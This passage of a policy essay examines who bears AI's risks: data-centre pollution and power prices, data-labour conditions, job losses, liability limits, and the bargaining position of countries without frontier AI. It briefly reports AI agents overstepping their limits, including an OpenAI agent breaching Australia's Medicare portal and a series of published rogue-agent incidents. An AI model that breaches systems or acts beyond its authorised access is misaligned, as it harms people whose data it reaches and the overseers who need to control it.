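Mengesha explains the gap as a collective action problem. Preparing for a joint response benefits everyone, but the company that prepares bears the burden and gives up some freedom to bargain with regulators and competitors. Uncertainty makes this worse. In laboratory games about climate change, players often avoided disaster when they knew exactly how much they had to contribute, but cooperation collapsed when that threshold was uncertain. AI companies do not know where their threshold is or what their rivals will do when they approach it.

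A provision in Anthropic's policy may even encourage a race. It allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without them. This protects Anthropic from being the only careful company, but it also means one company's carelessness can lead another to lower its safeguards.

Mengesha proposes that a public authority keep a register of response plans. Each company, cloud provider and agency would state in advance what it would do in a given scenario, what would trigger that action and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and contradictions, and could keep sensitive plans confidential. Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if the trigger occurred and they failed to act. The register should also raise fewer antitrust problems than a private pact, because companies would file their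 plans with a public body instead of negotiating them with one another. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's plan would have had to state how soon it would warn its rivals and the victim, and who had the authority to shut the agents down.

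## Who bears the risks of AI, and how are they passed on?

The people who profit from AI have more reason to help restrain it if its dangers reach them too. Sociologists have argued since the 1980s over whether wealth protects people from the dangers of modern industry.

### Beck's risk society

In "On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution", the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) argued that industry produces dangers along with wealth. In a poor country, politics is mostly a struggle over who gets the wealth. As a country grows richer, people also begin to fight over who has to live with the radiation, pesticides and dirty air.

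Beck wrote that risks often fall on people who are already poor, since unskilled workers are more likely to lose their jobs and cheap housing tends to stand near factories. But he thought it was becoming harder for the rich to buy their way out of risk, which he summarized as "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic". A rich family can buy cleaner food, but its water comes through the same pipes as everyone else's.

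He also expected dangers to return to the people who profit from them, which he called the boomerang effect. His example was West German farming, where the use of artificial fertiliser rose from 143 kilograms per hectare in 1951 to 378 in 1983. Grain yields only doubled, and intensive farming was wearing out the soil it depended on.

Farmers who can see this happening may still carry on, because responsibility is so divided. They say they need high yields to survive. The chemical companies sell only what the authorities have licensed, the authorities rely on scientists, and the scientists don't do the farming. Beck saw general complicity here, along with a general lack of responsibility. Responsibility for AI can be divided in a similar way. If an agent wipes a hospital's records, the developer can blame the business that deployed it, the business can blame the employee who gave the instruction,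 and all of them can say that no regulator objected.

### Curran's reply

Dean Curran (2013), in *Risk society and the distribution of bads*, accepts that societies distribute dangers as well as goods, but thinks Beck dismissed class because he had total catastrophes in mind. Most damage comes in degrees, and people can foresee some of it, so those with money can pay to reduce their exposure. Wealthier families leave a flood plain, for example, and poorer families move in because the rent is low. On this view, class matters more as dangers multiply, because there are more dangers that money can help people avoid.

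Curran's *Risk Mismatches and Inequalities* (2021) compares a group's share of the benefits from a risky activity with its share of the damage. Before the 2008 financial crisis, senior bankers earned money from risky investments even if those investments later failed. In Canada, mining, oil and gas employed 1.1 percent of workers but 7.1 percent of those in the top 1 percent of incomes in 2011, almost three times the figure for 1991. Curran accepts that many other people benefit from oil, but objects that groups' shares of the benefits do not match their shares of the damage. He also concedes that risks, unlike goods, have no common unit such as money, so his method can show the direction of a mismatch more easily than its size.

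### Which view fits AI?

Extinction fits Beck's view best, since money would protect nobody from it. Beck wrote that nuclear war destroys the aggressor too. But he noted that such a war leaves nobody to learn from it, whereas exhausted soil gives a farmer years of warning.

People who face the same danger may not have the same interest in avoiding it. Suppose a project has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise earns its founder $10 billion and saves a hospital cleaner $100 a year. Both run the same risk of death, but the founder stands to gain far more, so he may be drawn to a gamble that she finds absurd. Curran's comparison of shares explains this difference.

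A large cyberattack falls somewhere between the two views. If it closes the banks, even the richest depositors cannot withdraw money. But a family with savings can manage for a week without wages, while one living from payday to payday may miss the rent.

Beck listed unemployment among the risks that fall mostly on the lower classes. AI partly changes this because it can do the work of programmers and translators as well as clerks. Owning capital may become better protection than having a degree, since shareholders can gain when a company automates their own profession.

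Local pollution mostly supports Curran's argument, because people with money can live elsewhere. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that AI's environmental harm falls disproportionately on marginalised communities while a few rich organisations get the benefits. Their report for the German Informatics Society is based on a literature review and six interviews, so it gives good reasons to expect this pattern but does not measure it.

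### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is most vulnerable to AI's risks and who should deal with them. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

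The experts rated only those of the 24 risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. They spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They also scored seven groups from 1 to 5 for vulnerability and for responsibility.

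AI users and the affected public scored highest for vulnerability, with medians of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk. General-purpose AI developers typically scored 3 to 4, and companies that provide computing power, cloud services or data scored lowest, at about 2. General-purpose AI developers scored highest for responsibility, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, at 4 to 5. The affected public scored only 2 to 3.

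One of the 24 risks was competitive dynamics, a race between developers or states that makes unsafe releases more likely. Its average severity was 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 7 percent chance if they took practical and cost-effective precautions. Precautions helped less with the concentration of power, where the chance fell from 18 to 11 percent, and they left inequality and unemployment at 11 percent. The experts apparently thought it easier to reduce competitive pressure than to distribute the gains from competition. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined a different set.

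These percentages are opinions, and they are probably too high. Specialists in a danger tend to rate it as more likely than good general forecasters do, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The financial threshold is also fairly low for a worldwide catastrophe, since Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage.

The responsibility scores show that the experts largely agreed on who should act. This weakens one part of Beck's argument, that no one would be held to blame when so many parties are involved. But the responsible groups are not the ones most at risk. Saeri and colleagues call this moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when others bear the losses. They point out that air passengers depend on engineers in the same way, but airlines face stricter rules than AI companies do.

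The study cannot settle the argument between Beck and Curran because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how exposure varies with income. Their category of "affected stakeholders" includes both billionaires and low-paid workers. We have to look at particular cases to see how losses reach people with less power.

### Siting

A company can place the dirty or harmful part of its business among people who will receive little of the profit. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, runs its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that dozens of temporary gas turbines power their expansion. In *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, published in February 2026, the journalist Evan Simon presented images of turbines running in a Black community in Mississippi and reported that the company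 was defying federal clean-air rules.

The site is near the Mississippi border. In November, *Elon Musk's Gas-Powered xAI Data Centers Are Running Into A Big Problem* (Loynds, 2026) reported that xAI had more generators than it had disclosed and that most were in Mississippi. People in Memphis can hear the generators and breathe their emissions, but they can't vote in Mississippi, which grants the permits.

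Residents of both states have gone to court. *Musk's xAI and SpaceX hit with data-centre noise lawsuit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first case, over noise, covers about 10,000 people in Mississippi. In September the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2026) announced another for residents of southern Memphis, who say that noise and pollution have spoiled the use of their homes. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI over pollution. *Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution* (Chen, 2026) reported on 1 November that a judge had allowed the case to go ahead. The ruling does not find that the company broke the law.

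Moving away may not solve the residents' problem, even for those who can afford it. Beck noted that land prices fall near planned power stations. Homeowners there still own their property, but it is worth less, and they bear that loss even if they leave.

Data centres also impose a cost on households much further away, through electricity bills. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington DC, holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. Suppose households need 100 units of this capacity at $30 each and pay $3,000. A new data centre needs five more units, and the extra demand doubles the price to $60. The data centre pays $300 and the households now pay $6,000. Its arrival has cost the households an extra $3,000, even though everyone pays the same price per unit.

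*Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group, reports that PJM's capacity price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329.17 for 2026–27. Customers of the two main Illinois utilities were paying 29 to 50 percent more for their electricity supply than two years earlier. PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four capacity auctions to data centres, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). Capacity is only part of the cost of power, however. In August, *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) put data centres' share of all wholesale costs so far that year at 9 percent.

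Poorer households feel the increase most. An extra $20 a month takes 1.2 percent of a $20,000 annual income and 0.12 percent of a $200,000 one.

Sherman warns that a town cannot keep its electricity bills down by refusing a data centre, because the electricity auctions cover many states. A town that refuses avoids the noise but still pays the higher price, and it loses the tax revenue to a neighbour. Each town therefore has a reason to accept a data centre even if the whole region would be better off with fewer.

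PJM has proposed one way to shift the cost back to large new users. Under its August plan, those that bring no supply of their own would lose power first in an emergency from June 2027, and PJM would stop buying capacity for them (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

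### Subcontracting

AI companies need people to label images, grade answers and remove disturbing material from training data. If a company employs these people, it has to pay them in slack weeks and may owe them sick pay. If it buys the work through a platform or contractor, it pays for finished tasks, and the workers bear the risk of having no tasks next week.

For *'Ghostcrafting AI'* (2025), Rahman and Sultana spent eight months with platform workers in Bangladesh and interviewed 34 people, 15 of whom had labelled data. The workers described low wages and unreliable payments. The platforms' algorithms gave less prominence to people who stopped working for a while or whose ratings fell, so a worker who was ill for a week could lose future work as well as that week's pay. Clients made workers sign non-disclosure agreements and forbade them to show completed projects to the next client.

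Many of the workers nevertheless saw this work as prestigious in their poor communities, and they had chosen it over local jobs. The sample is small, and many participants also did design or web work, so the findings describe online freelancing in general as much as AI work.

Content moderation can also transfer psychological harm from users to workers. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), Time magazine reported that staff of the contractor Sama in Nairobi had read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could train a filter to keep such text from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2. Some told Time that the work had left them with lasting mental scars. Such conditions are one reason data workers have begun to organise.

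### Exposure of outsiders

An AI system can also harm people who don't work for its developer, buy from it or live near its machines. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

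The delay was itself a harm, because for about three months the officials responsible for the portal did not know about the breach and could not investigate it or warn anyone. If the agent had taken the records of millions of patients, the same delay would have given criminals about three months to exploit them before officials could respond. Australians could not have avoided the risk by choosing a more careful AI company, because they had never chosen OpenAI.

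How much blame OpenAI deserves for the delay depends on when its staff discovered the breach. But a company in this position has an incentive to wait, because early disclosure brings immediate bad publicity while most of the benefit of a warning goes to the victims. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

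### Employment

When an employer automates a job, it keeps the savings, and the person who held the job bears most of the loss. Investors can spread their money across hundreds of companies so that one company's failure hardly hurts them, but a translator with twenty years' experience has only one career and cannot diversify in the same way.

Workers who lose their jobs can earn less for years afterwards. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs when their employers shrank or closed in the 1980s. Several years later, they still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have.

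Labour's falling share of the American economy is the broadest sign that income is moving from workers to owners. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that this put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. In an economy of about $30 trillion, each percentage point is worth roughly $300 billion a year.

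Workers' pay can rise even as labour's share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 104 while labour's share drops from 50.5 to 49.6 percent, workers' total income grows by about 2 percent and all other income by about 6 percent. The figure also does not show how much of the change AI has caused, since labour's share had been declining for decades before ChatGPT.

If AI were already replacing workers across the economy, output per hour should be rising unusually fast. In the third quarter it was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A large change in one task can have a smaller effect on the final product. In software, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI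 boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). A company that can write code almost three times as fast may still need its programmers to decide what to build and check that it works.

Averages can hide losses in particular groups. Using American payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology may explain part of this. If the effect is real, employers are adjusting mostly by hiring fewer beginners, and people who were never hired do not appear in counts of dismissals.

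Some highly educated people at the start of their careers are worried about AI. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. The survey measured fear rather than job losses, and the most worried researchers may have been the most likely to reply. But few people have spent more years learning a single skill, and they can't get those years back if the pay for it collapses.

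By the end of 2026, the evidence for a shift in income was stronger than the evidence for mass unemployment. Shareholders gained, and experienced workers who use AI well probably did too. The clearest signs of loss were among people starting their careers.

### Why a company cannot pay for a catastrophe

Limited liability weakens the threat of being sued for very large harms. The owners of a limited company can lose what they put into it, but victims cannot claim the owners' houses or other investments. Victims can collect at most what the company is worth, plus any insurance.

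Suppose an AI project has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. A company worth $500 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so its share of the expected loss is at most $5 billion. The public bears the other $95 billion. If the company expects a profit of $20 billion before damages, the project is worth $15 billion to the company. If nobody else benefits, it is an expected loss of $80 billion for the world as a whole.

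The same problem discourages precautions. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to the world but only $2.5 billion to the company. If it cost $10 billion, a company that considered only its own finances would not pay for it. As in the race between states, decision-makers who bear a small share of the losses will take risks they would otherwise avoid.

The company's share falls even further if it has borrowed heavily, because lenders also have claims on its assets. Its executives may lose even less. An executive who has already sold shares worth $1 billion keeps the money if the company fails ten years later, much like Curran's bankers. But executives have families and reputations, and a disaster of this size would hurt them in non-financial ways. The calculation shows that the financial incentive is weak, but it doesn't measure how much conscience and fear might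 add.

### Insurance and strict liability

Under negligence law, victims usually have to prove that a company was careless, which is hard when even its engineers cannot fully explain what an AI system did. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not anyone can show it was at fault. If an AI agent does $1 billion of damage and the victims have a 30 percent chance of proving carelessness, the company can expect to pay $300 million under a negligence rule and the full $1 billion under strict liability. For accidents of this size, strict liability gives the company the right incentive to prevent harm.

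Strict liability does much less for the $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected payment rises from $1.5 billion to $5 billion, a twentieth of the expected loss, because the company still has only $500 billion. Victims must also still show which system caused the harm, which is difficult if several companies' agents took part. And no rule about damages can deter anyone from causing extinction, because no court would remain and nobody would be left to sue.

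Compulsory insurance would provide more money to compensate victims and give insurers a reason to check AI companies' safety long before an accident. But the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital in total, so no insurer could honestly promise to pay $10 trillion. Insurers also use past claims to set prices and rely on accidents happening separately. There are no past claims for an AI catastrophe, and one could hit every policyholder at once.

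Nuclear power stations were Beck's example of something that private companies would not insure. In the United States, private insurers do cover the first $500 million or so of damage from a reactor accident. After that, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the Fukushima accident at roughly ten times that. The pool would not cover a disaster of that size, but it gives each operator a financial interest in the safety of the others. A similar pool of AI companies would create some of the shared downside that Askell and colleagues think encourages caution.

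Another proposal, in the legal scholar Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is for courts to award extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The company would then pay, while still solvent, for the risk of harms too large for it to compensate. In the example, the uncovered expected loss is $95 billion. If the project also has a 30 percent chance of causing one of these smaller accidents, the extra damages would have to be about $317 billion to cover that loss. A company worth $500 billion could just about pay this, but American courts usually keep such awards below ten times the ordinary damages. If the smaller accident did $1 billion of harm, they would probably allow less than $10 billion.

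Both remedies work best for harms that are serious but that someone can afford to compensate, such as pollution, data breaches and moderate cyberattacks. No one can pay for the largest harms, so somebody has to limit the activity before it causes them.

### Would slowing AI hurt the poor?

Poor people also stand to gain from AI, perhaps more than the rich, who already have good doctors and teachers. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised pupils' maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), an AI system reached the right diagnosis in 80 percent of simulated emergency cases, compared with 47 percent for generalist physicians. Even a less accurate system could save lives where there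 is no doctor within a day's travel.

The strongest pupils in Sierra Leone gained most from the tutor, so it may widen gaps within a class while narrowing the gap between countries. Research on simulated patients cannot show whether a real clinic has the tests and drugs that a diagnosis calls for.

*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies. Of the studies on income, 55 percent predicted that AI's effect would be mostly positive, as did 51 percent of those on health. But 57 percent of the studies on inequality and 48 percent of those on employment predicted a mostly negative effect. People may therefore become healthier and better off while falling further behind the owners of AI. More than half of the studies on well-being were theoretical, and the review's main searches stopped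 at the end of 2024, before many of today's systems existed. Only 1 percent looked at how producing AI affects the people who label its data or live near its mines and data centres. The studies may therefore understate the harm to poor people, because so few cover some of the places where it occurs.

Delaying AI can also cause deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new generation of AI would save 100,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. A two-year delay would then lead to 200,000 deaths. To prevent as many deaths as it caused, the delay would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by only 0.02 percentage points. For a disaster that would kill a million people, the lower limit for a catastrophe in the Delphi study, the required reduction would be 20 percentage points. The study's experts expected practical precautions to lower the risk from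 competition by about half that much. The case for slowing down on behalf of the poor is therefore strong if AI could kill hundreds of millions of people, but weak if the worst disaster would kill a million.

A slowdown would hurt people with little money in other ways. Platform workers in Dhaka would lose orders if companies trained fewer models, and they would get no redundancy pay. But households in Illinois might pay less for electricity. Poor countries would also suffer badly in a global disaster because they have the smallest reserves of food, money and medical care.

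The effects of an AI slowdown depend on what is limited. If the limit applied only to training the most powerful new models, the AI tutor in Sierra Leone would still run, and developers could keep making it cheaper and better suited to local schools. Limiting data centre construction, however, might raise the price of every lesson.

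## What can countries without frontier AI bargain for?

The United States and China agreed on their AI dialogue in September 2026 without any other country taking part, though an AI disaster that began in either country could spread anywhere. Almost none of the other 190 or so governments has a frontier AI company to restrain. Those without one have to get cheaper access or safer models from the two leaders, and their chances depend on what the leaders need from them.

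### Where the chips and companies are

American developers produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers 35 and South Korean developers eight, according to South Korean government figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion that year. China's reported private investment was only $12.4 billion, but that figure leaves out much of the money the state directs. Five American technology companies were expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI.

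Computing power, like investment, is concentrated in a few countries. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China 15 percent. The New York Times, drawing on Oxford University research, reported in *The Global A.I. Divide* (2025) that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI.

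A country hosts computing power if the chips are on its territory, whoever owns them. It rents computing power if its companies and universities pay to use chips in another country. A host can tax a data centre, inspect it or cut off its electricity, which a country that only rents cannot do. But renting avoids paying for hardware that will be out of date in a few years.

Hosting a computing cluster does not guarantee control over it. Japan's Noetra project, which develops AI for robots and factories, plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. That should be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer. But Brookings points out that the cluster will remain exposed to American jurisdiction, because Washington can set conditions on the export of Nvidia's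 chips. To stay near the frontier, Japan would also need research staff, algorithms and a steady supply of newer chips.

In June 2026, countries that rent access to frontier AI learned that the US could cut off its allies without warning. Anthropic had just extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreigners (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. Washington later lifted the order.

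### Growth, security and access

Middle powers, such as Britain, Japan and South Korea, are countries with enough wealth or industry to influence world affairs but little prospect of matching the two leaders in AI. They want economic growth and a share of the AI industry. They also want the strongest models for their own security.

How much a country loses by being cut off from frontier AI depends on what Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, the country can switch to a model that anyone can download. If progress is fast and the gap is wide, the United States has the means and the motive to ration access.

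Many poorer countries have more basic needs. In *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026), an expert from Ghana says that technology companies prefer communities with smartphones, electricity and fast internet. These countries also want training, models that work in local languages and control over their own data. Brazil, India and Indonesia have both kinds of interests because they have large industries as well as many poor people.

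### Safety rules as a barrier and as protection

Governments that put access to AI first have reason to distrust safety rules, because rules requiring expensive tests favour countries that can already carry them out. According to Xinhua, Song Haitao, a member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, said in July that the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) generally lacks the capacity to evaluate models, audit their safety or set standards. He sees open-source AI as a way to adapt the technology to local needs, so a ban on publishing powerful models could deprive these countries of their best option.

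The June cut-off strengthened this suspicion. Foreigners mostly worried about the American "kill switch" rather than treating the cut-off as a warning about what the models could do, according to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on a workshop held that month. The memo also reports that catastrophic risk resonates little in many countries, where dependence on foreign companies and the loss of informal work seem more urgent.

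Other people see rules as the only protection available. Oguine and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in 10 countries, including Kenya, Zambia, Bangladesh and Jamaica. The experts described companies taking data without consent, designing systems abroad and leaving local people with little say in how those systems work. Only 14 of the 62 people the researchers identified completed interviews, so the interviews are good evidence of what some experts fear but little evidence of how common those fears are. A government that cannot test a model itself also relies on someone else to have tested it properly.

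These views conflict less than they seem to, because "safety rules" can mean very different things. A poor country could reasonably support a limit on training the most powerful models, which restrains a few companies in two countries, and oppose a limit on who may download a model, which can exclude a university in Nairobi. However, a limit on training would also delay the cheap models that follow the most powerful ones.

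### The forums

Countries without frontier AI can take part in several international forums, but none of them can restrain the companies that matter most.

| Forum | Members | Powers | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023 to 2026 | Governments and companies that the host invites | None; all promises are voluntary | Declarations and company safety promises |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Publishes a yearly report | Preliminary report in July 2026 |
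| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion only | First session in July 2026, next in May 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members | A council can make decisions for the organisation | Treaty signed in July 2026; China ratified first, in November |

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China were among them. In Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies. In 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. In February 2026, New Delhi hosted the first of these summits in the Global South. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which stressed wider access to AI but contained no binding commitments. As the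 summits included more of the countries that AI affects, discussion shifted away from catastrophic harm, partly because those countries had other priorities.

Every country has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, which approved the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, 2026). The United States could not block the panel, but the panel has no authority to give it orders. In its first report, the panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

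The Global Dialogue brought people from nearly 170 states to Geneva in July. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), they did not share a basis for discussion. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted rules grounded in human rights law, while a joint statement by China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The delegations also offered very little on how to stop AI from threatening peace. Access to the technology was the only recurring theme.

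### China's organisation and the American response

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The members now include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa. The treaty covers only civilian AI and provides for training, shared standards and a service to match countries that need AI with suppliers.

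The legal scholar Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) explains that the treaty takes effect after only three ratifications. Its council needs two thirds of the members for a quorum, and decides by consensus if it can, or otherwise by two thirds of those voting. A decision could take as few as 18 votes if all 38 founding members ratify, and as few as two if there are only three members. The council may also accept money from companies, so Chinese AI developers could help fund a body that writes standards for their products.

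China has something real to offer. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes plans for about 5,000 training places, along with cheap Chinese models that are free to download. But it also reports that Chinese agencies had discussed whether to let foreigners keep downloading them. China's October export proposal would simplify licensing for open-source models, which is reassuring, but China would still decide whether to allow their export. The Central European Institute of Asian Studies is sceptical for a different reason: on present evidence, it thinks WAICO mostly groups together things China was already doing with individual countries.

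The United States has its own bloc, Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories by September and aims to secure the AI industry's supply of minerals, chips and other inputs. Kazakhstan joined it in June and became a founding member of China's organisation three weeks later. Kazakhstan has critical minerals, cheap electricity and a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, to build a "data center valley". "Everyone is hedging," a former Kazakh diplomat told the Associated Press (ABC News, *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, 2026).

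The United States wants countries to stop hedging between it and China on AI. The State Department has said that countries can't be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantial part in a rival vision of AI. Brookings describes an unsent draft letter that goes further, ruling out membership of any "duplicative" initiative whose expectations conflict with American ones. That wording is broad enough to cover a club of middle powers that had nothing to do with China. Countries such as Kazakhstan can bargain with both sides as long as neither is sure of their support. Forcing a country to choose may briefly lead each side to offer more, but the country has much less to bargain with once it has chosen.

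### The invisibility hypothesis

All this bargaining assumes that the leaders will go on needing other countries. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) ask what happens if they don't. They hypothesise that even before AI replaces anybody, AI systems will come to decide who gets loans, contracts and insurance, and will favour people whose identity, sales and work they can check from digital records. Lechuga López and Lara call these people machine-legible. Others would become economically invisible, even if their work is as useful as ever.

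An automated lender might refuse a loan to a woman who sells vegetables for cash in Lagos because it finds no record of her sales. Without the loan, she couldn't expand or open a business account, so she would still have no records, and the next lender would refuse her too. She would lose her chance of credit even though no machine can do her job.

Lechuga López and Lara then describe three possible futures under AI that can do most intellectual work. In the best, expert medicine and education are cheap everywhere, and where someone is born no longer matters. In the worst, rich regions no longer need the labour of poor ones or care much about their markets, and poor countries' political leverage collapses. Colonial rulers exploited people but depended on their work, so those people had some power to resist by withholding it. People whose work nobody needs would not have that power. Lechuga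 López and Lara think a middle course is most likely, in which inequality deepens gradually without an obvious break.

The paper doesn't measure exclusion, and AI might reduce it, contrary to the first step of the argument. AI could read a photograph of the trader's handwritten account book, or interview her in Yoruba, and make her visible to lenders for the first time. The more serious claim is that countries could lose leverage. The Philippines has nearly two million people in call centres and other outsourced office work. If AI takes over that work, foreign companies will have less reason to care about the country's stability or its government's wishes.

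### What leverage remains

Countries also have leverage that does not depend on labour.

| Source | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Congo, Kazakhstan, Indonesia | Buyers find other mines or substitutes |
| Energy and sites | Kazakhstan, Brazil, the Gulf states | Companies can build elsewhere |
| Markets and local data | India, the European Union | A ban also hurts local users |
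| Votes | Every UN member | General Assembly resolutions are rarely binding |
| Chip-making inputs | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | The suppliers depend on American technology or protection |

The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines about 70 percent of the world's cobalt, tested the first kind of leverage in 2025. It stopped exports in February and replaced the ban with quotas in October, and the price of cobalt more than doubled over the year. So a poor country can force rich buyers to pay more. But high prices encourage manufacturers to use batteries without cobalt. The Stanford memo describes this leverage as an asset that loses value, because a country may be able to use it only once before its customers look for alternatives.

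Countries without frontier AI can offer sites for data centres, but a data centre gives its host less bargaining power than a mine does. Before a foreign company builds a mine, the host country has to attract it, but afterwards the company cannot move the mine and the host can demand better terms. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. The chips in a data centre are worth little after several years, so if the host demands too much, the owner can put the next generation in another country. Local opposition to data centres in the United States may nevertheless make foreign sites more valuable.

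This evidence suggests that poor countries will keep some leverage, but their poorer citizens may still not benefit. Lechuga López and Lara accept that in the worst case, land and resources would still matter but there would be little local participation. A government can sell cobalt or rent out a desert without asking much of its citizens, and the money can stay with a small elite. Poor citizens gain only if they have some power over their government. Countries with small markets and no scarce resources have little to offer except their votes.

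### Could middle powers press the two leaders?

Control over chip-making inputs is the strongest leverage held by countries outside the two leaders. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory used with them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend that middle powers look for such chokepoints, because they are useful in almost every future and most useful in the most dangerous ones. Brookings lists many of the same strengths but warns against using them to apply pressure, because that would invite confrontation.

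A threat to withhold these inputs is believable only if the countries making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coalition stops selling the United States an essential input. The United States loses $100 billion a year for three years, until it can make its own. The coalition loses $40 billion a year in sales for ten years, because the United States does not go back to buying from it. The embargo costs the United States $300 billion and the coalition $400 billion, so the coalition would lose money by carrying it out for a concession worth $100 billion.

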